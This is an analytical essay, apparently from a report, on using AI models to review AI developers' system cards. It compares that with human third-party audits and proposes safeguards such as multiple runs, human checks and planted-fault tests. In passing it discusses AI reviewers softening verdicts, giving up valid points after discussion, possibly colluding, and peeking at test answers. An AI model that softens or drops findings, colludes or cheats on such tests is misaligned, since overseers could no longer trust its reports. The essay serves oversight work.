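The table applies the same criteria to three kinds of review. All the published AI reviews belong in the first column. The second column describes a hypothetical review in which an outside organisation runs a model of its own choice under an agreement like METR's. The third is based mainly on METR's reviews and on the terms for embedded evaluators.

| Criterion | AI review by the developer's own model | AI review by an outside body | Human third-party review |
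|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else selects the reviewer | No | Partly: the developer may select the body, but the body selects the model | Partly: the developer usually selects, though Anthropic's Trust must approve reviewers under its policy |
| The reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for money | No | Depends on who pays the body | Varies: Anthropic pays Faculty, but some nonprofits would use their own funds |
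| The reviewer sees the internal record | Yes, much of it | Only if the developer lets an outside model read it | Partly: selected documents and answers, or wider access for embedded teams |
| The reviewer can question staff and obtain new evidence | Not in the published set-up | Yes, through the body's staff | Yes |
| The verdict comes in time for the release | Yes, but often too late for new experiments | Possibly | Not in METR's reviews of Opus 4 and 4.6 |
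| The reviewer can publish disagreement | Only through the developer | Depends on the contract | Usually, within confidentiality limits; Anthropic held a veto in 2026 |
| The reviewer can object publicly to redactions | Only if the developer prints the objection | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes, under Anthropic's policy and Apollo's terms |
| Someone outside the developer answers for the verdict | No | Yes | Yes |

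The first column does best on access and speed but does badly on nearly everything related to independence. An AI review by the developer's own model is closer to an internal check, like the work of Anthropic's Stress-Testing team, than to outside review. Internal checks are useful, and most companies have them, but they don't normally count as audits.

The second column looks better mainly because it includes people, who could ask questions, insist on their right to publish and take responsibility for mistakes while the model did the reading. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended something similar for Anthropic's internal work. It advised using several different language models for important reviews, such as searches for training tasks that reward power-seeking, and having people check the models' judgments. METR hoped this would reduce the risk that models collude or that a single model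 misses something important. Each of Anthropic's published AI reviews comes from one model.

Independence can't make up for poor tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A fully independent reviewer who relied on the same tests as the developer could reach the same wrong conclusion.

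### A help to outside reviewers or a substitute for them?

The best argument for AI reviews is that they cover material that outside reviewers don't. METR spent three to ten weeks on each of its first three reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments. Anthropic published five system cards with AI reviews in less than five months, and no outside group has offered to compare each one with the company's internal discussions before release. If the alternative is no comparison, it is better to have an AI model make a flawed one.

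An AI review can also give outsiders something to ask about. After Mythos 5's review of the 5.1 card, for example, METR or another evaluator with access could ask to see the two partner observations that the card did not describe.

The opposite worry is that companies will treat an AI review as a reason to do without outside reviewers. An AI review is much less trouble because the company doesn't have to negotiate a contract, show trade secrets to someone who might later work for a competitor, or wait for someone else to finish. It also looks much like an outside review to a hurried reader, since it has its own heading, contains some criticism and ends with a response from the company. A developer under pressure to release a model could point to it whenever someone asked who had checked the report.

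There is little sign that this has happened at Anthropic. Anthropic dropped behavioural testing by outside partners from the opening list of methods in its Opus 5 assessment, which could have been a step in that direction. But in the following months it worked with METR on the security incidents, and then gave METR employee-level access. Outside scrutiny grew in the same year that AI reviews became routine.

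But the growth followed a series of embarrassing incidents, and public attention may not last. Most of the arrangements are pilots, and none of the promises from September is legally binding. Once the pilots end and a company has to decide whether to pay for outside reviewers again, it will be more likely to replace them with its own model, especially if that model's reviews have been favourable. In most cases, Anthropic's policy would not stop it from relying on the cheaper model reviews.

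Other developers may be more tempted than Anthropic to rely on AI reviews alone. Anthropic adopted AI reviews while it was already working with METR and the UK AI Security Institute. A company with no such relationships could copy only the AI review, which requires no outside organization's cooperation, and say it was following Anthropic's example.

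## How should an AI review be run and published so that readers can weigh it?

Anthropic publishes its review prompt, so other developers can reuse it. To judge a review, readers also need to know what the model could read, how many times it ran and what staff did with its answer. The table sets out a fuller procedure, with the steps in order.

| Step | Used so far? |
|---|---|
| Freeze the draft | Proposal |
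| Define the internal record and list what the model can't see | Partly: Anthropic describes the access in general terms |
| Keep earlier reviews out of reach | Yes, but only by asking the model not to read them |
| Ask for specific faults with evidence, as well as a verdict | Partly: one reviewing model supplied an unpublished list of concerns |
| Run several independent reviews, at least one with another developer's model | Proposal |
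| Have a person check every reported fault | Partly: staff answered each published reservation about the 5.1 models |
| Publish the request and the access | Mostly, since May 2026 |
| Publish the number of runs, the first outputs and a log of changes | Proposal |

### Before the model starts reading

Freezing the draft means saving one exact version, giving it to every reviewer and recording all later edits. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a criticism refers to a sentence that is still in the card. The developer could keep the frozen draft private and publish its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file would change the hash, so an auditor who later received the draft could confirm that it was the version the model had read.

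An earlier review of the first complete draft would also make sense, because staff would still have time for new experiments. It could look for missing tests, leaving the later review to check for misleading sentences.

The reviewing model should get the whole card, even if its job is to judge one section. Mythos Preview also reviewed the alignment section of the Claude Sonnet 5 card. According to Anthropic, it first raised a minor concern about two regressions, not mentioned in the draft, in how Sonnet 5 followed messaging guidelines for suicidal users. Anthropic has historically treated that subject as outside the alignment section. After a brief conversation with a human about the section's intended coverage, Mythos Preview wrote a revised review without this concern. That may have been the right decision, but a model that has only the alignment section can't check whether the regressions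 appear elsewhere in the card.

Next, the developer should define the internal record by listing the channels, test results and incident logs that the model can search, and the dates they cover. The developer should also list what the model can't see and why, by category if the details are sensitive. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's system cards whether the internal discussion that its reviewing models couldn't search was routine or the most sensitive part.

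The developer should also block the model's access to earlier reviews, rather than just asking it not to read them. Once the new review is finished, the developer can give the earlier reviews to a fresh instance and ask which of their requests still haven't been met. That would restore the follow-up that Anthropic's reviews now lack.

### Ask for faults as well as a verdict

For each fault, the reviewing model should quote the passage, link to the evidence against it, rate its severity and suggest a correction, because a verdict like "broadly accurate" gives staff nothing to check. In the Sonnet 5 review, Mythos Preview noted that the public wording was "somewhat gentler" than an internal summary in one place, and considered this normal discretion for an author. It didn't say which place, so readers can't decide whether they agree.

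Anthropic already offers a similar product feature called Reviewer, which checks Claude's work. Each finding includes the claim, the evidence and a link into the transcript, and Claude then either corrects the work or explains why the finding doesn't apply. Reviewer can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow from the method, but it doesn't judge whether the method was the right choice. A reviewer of safety reports needs to be asked separately about the choice of method, for example which result would have contradicted each key finding and whether anyone ran a test that could have produced that result.

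Reporting standards can supply more questions. The most relevant is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up after consulting 23 experts. It covers how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but several of its questions would suit an alignment assessment:

- Which exact version of the model did staff test?
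- How many times did they run the test, and how uncertain is the result?
- If a model graded the answers, did anyone compare its grades with those of people or other models?
- What result would have overturned the conclusion, and did staff write this down beforehand?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?
- Did anyone disagree about what the results meant?

A reviewer who asked the first question about every result would have a good chance of finding mix-ups between snapshots like those in the Opus 5 draft. The last two questions matter most for a reviewer with access to Slack, because a published card may show no sign of a disagreement or a rushed deadline.

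Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include stating concretely what would falsify the conclusions.

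One of their examples shows how a checklist can draw attention to a seemingly minor detail. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous capability.

No trial appears to have had language models apply STREAM itself, but models have applied other checklists to model documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) had three models label each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and used the majority label as the score. Covering 50 AI models cost less than $3. *ES-Trace* (2026) had a language model judge how well the documentation of code-writing models covered 20 ethical topics, then verified that all 2,589 snippets the model had cited as evidence occurred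 in the source text. This check is worth copying because it takes little effort and catches invented quotations, though a real quotation may still not support the point. The method wasn't completely reliable, since the model gave no answer on transparency for two model cards within the output limit.

These checklists measure disclosure. A developer can describe a bad test thoroughly and get full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM does not cover the quality of the tests. A model that fills in a checklist should therefore also have to answer the open-ended question of what is wrong or missing.

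### How a short public summary can soften the verdict

Anthropic ends its prompt by asking the reviewing model for a "short summary of your opinion which would be suitable for publication". The request is reasonable, but it could make the verdict milder in three ways. One paragraph has little room for minor points, which may be serious when taken together. The model may also shift from giving its own opinion to writing on the company's behalf, as Mythos 5 did when it used "we" for Anthropic in the Opus 5 review. And because the model gets the confidentiality rules along with the question, it may leave out a concern that it could have described safely in general terms.

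The evidence for softening is suggestive but limited. Anthropic found the Mythos 5 review slightly warmer than the list of concerns behind it. For Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview's first output also included a concern that the draft included too little about the model leaking confidential information without being asked. After investigating further, Mythos Preview concluded that such leaks were no more common overall than in previous models, and the printed review doesn't mention them. But a behaviour can deserve more discussion even if its rate hasn't risen. Readers know about this concern only because Anthropic described it in the caption.

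A developer could measure how the expectation of publication affects a review by giving several instances the same draft and telling only half of them that their reviews will be published. If those instances report fewer or milder faults than the others, the expectation is affecting the verdict.

Requesting the full report and the public summary separately would be safer. The reviewing model first writes a full private report for staff, with no length limit and no mention of publication. The developer saves that report before asking for a public summary. The summary should state how many concerns the full report contains, how many of them it describes and why it leaves out the rest. For example, it might state that it describes 11 of the 14 concerns, omitting two at a partner's request and one because it could help attackers.

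Someone outside the company can then read both versions and check that the summary is fair. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for sensitive test details: the developer shows them to an independent third party and prints that party's statement in the report. A developer's lawyers may dislike having a long list of known faults on file, since a court or regulator could ask for it, but that also gives staff a reason to take the list seriously.

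### Several reviews and a person to check them

A model's review may differ from one run to the next, so the developer should decide in advance how many reviews to run. Each should use a fresh instance without access to the other reviewers' notes. At least one review should come from another developer's model, either an open-weight model with access to the internal record or a stronger model given only the draft.

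The spread between runs also helps readers weigh a review. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, ran a model judge 15 times on each report and printed the variation in its scores beside the variation among human reviewers. The paper also acknowledges that it set no minimum scores beforehand, although its framework calls for this to prevent anyone from choosing a threshold to fit the results. With a minimum of 0.80 on every dimension, the paper's system would have failed on two.

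Two reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that the first review finds 8 real faults, the second finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second review found half of the first one's faults (4 of 8), so if it finds about half of all faults, its 6 suggest a total of 12:

8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two reviews found 10 different faults between them, which leaves about 2 undetected. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If both tend to overlook omissions, the true number left will be higher, so it is better to treat the estimate as a minimum.

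A person has to check every fault the AI reports, because models raise false alarms. Reed and colleagues' procedure for applying STREAM is a good example to follow. For most tests, two of the three researchers worked separately and recorded the evidence and a short reason for each judgment. All three then discussed the disagreements, settling a few by majority vote, and sent their conclusions to the companies for objections before finalising them.

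An AI reviewer's comments on a passage should be checked by someone who didn't write it. Staff should also save the model's first output before discussing it with the model. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also lead an agreeable model to give up a valid point, and without the first output nobody can tell which happened.

### What to publish

Readers would then need the following, most of which could go in an appendix:

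- The full request, including operational notes. Anthropic prints the main prompt but only describes its note about earlier reviews.
- The name of each reviewing model, what it could search and what it couldn't.
- The number of reviews started, finished and discarded, with a reason for each one discarded.
- The first output of each review, with visible gaps where staff have removed confidential material.
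- A log of every reported fault, the decision about it and any change to the text.

The log would have made clear what "We made revisions in response to this review" meant in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic already puts a changelog at the front of some cards for corrections made after publication, and could use the same format for changes made before publication. The log should also include reported faults that were rejected, since the reasons for rejecting them may be the most informative part.

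Outsiders could also compare developers more easily if developers all published the same facts about their AI reviews. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes this kind of comparison for system cards. It examines that card's transparency, verifiability and reporting practices, and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

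### Testing the reviewer with planted faults

Even a fully documented review doesn't show how many faults the reviewer tends to miss. The developer can estimate this by planting known faults in a copy of the draft and counting how many the reviewer finds, as researchers have done with scientific papers.

Suppose staff plant 20 faults in a copy of the assessment by deleting caveats, changing numbers and removing incidents, and keep a list of the changes. The reviewing model gets this copy with the usual prompt and access, and finds 13 of the faults. Its recall is 13/20, or 65%.

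The model found 13 of the 20 faults, a recall of 65%, but with so few faults, luck could have affected this result a lot. The 95% interval, which covers the true recall rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 41% to 85%. If the true recall were about 41%, the model would find 13 or more faults only 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 85%, the model would find 13 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The model could therefore be a poor reviewer or a good one. Using 80 faults would make the interval about half as wide.

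The total can also hide large differences between kinds of fault. The 13 might be 6 out of 7 deleted caveats, 5 out of 7 changed numbers and only 2 out of 6 removed incidents. The last figure matters most to a reader worried about omissions, but 2 out of 6 gives an interval from about 4% to 78%. A developer that can plant only 20 faults may learn more by making them all omissions.

Staff should also count false alarms. If the model reports 17 faults besides the 13 planted ones it found, and a person confirms 5 of those 17, then 18 of its 30 complaints are correct, a precision of 60%. The test would then have found 5 real faults in the draft. Staff should count how many of the 13 planted faults reach the short public summary, too. If only 4 do, the summary would cover 20% of the 20 planted faults, even though the model found 65%.

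Anyone who tests a reviewing model by planting faults in a document has to keep the answers hidden from it. A model with access to Slack, for example, might find the original draft there and compare the two versions. Planting twenty faults in one document could also make the model unusually suspicious, so it would be better to spread them over several copies.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones. When staff change a number, the correct one usually remains in the internal record and perhaps elsewhere in the draft. Any incident they remove is one that somebody considered important enough to include, and people have probably discussed it at length. Real omissions are more likely to be borderline cases that staff barely discussed.

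A real error can also be in the record itself. Anthropic disclosed in the 5.1 card that some prompt-injection results in earlier cards were mislabeled. Gray Swan, the outside company that ran the tests, had meant to switch off extended reasoning in some runs, but a changed default left it on for the Claude 5 models. These results were outside the alignment section, so no AI review had covered them. But a reviewer who compared the cards with Gray Swan's results would probably have found the same wrong label in both and missed the error. The 65% is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of recall for real faults.

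The main drawback is the staff time needed just before a release. If each planted fault takes 20 minutes to write and check, 20 faults take almost seven hours. Comparing 30 complaints with the list of faults, at ten minutes each, takes another five. These timings are guesses, but they add up to about 12 hours, compared with the "over a hundred hours" of expert time that Anthropic reported for the whole Opus 4.8 assessment. Staff must also make sure that no planted fault ends up in the real card.

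A developer can avoid the rush by running the exercise between releases on an old draft, with the internal record cut off at the draft's date. But the reviewing model must not have seen the published card in training. Anthropic gives Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, so it may already know the Opus 4.7 card from April and would be better tested on a draft of a later card.
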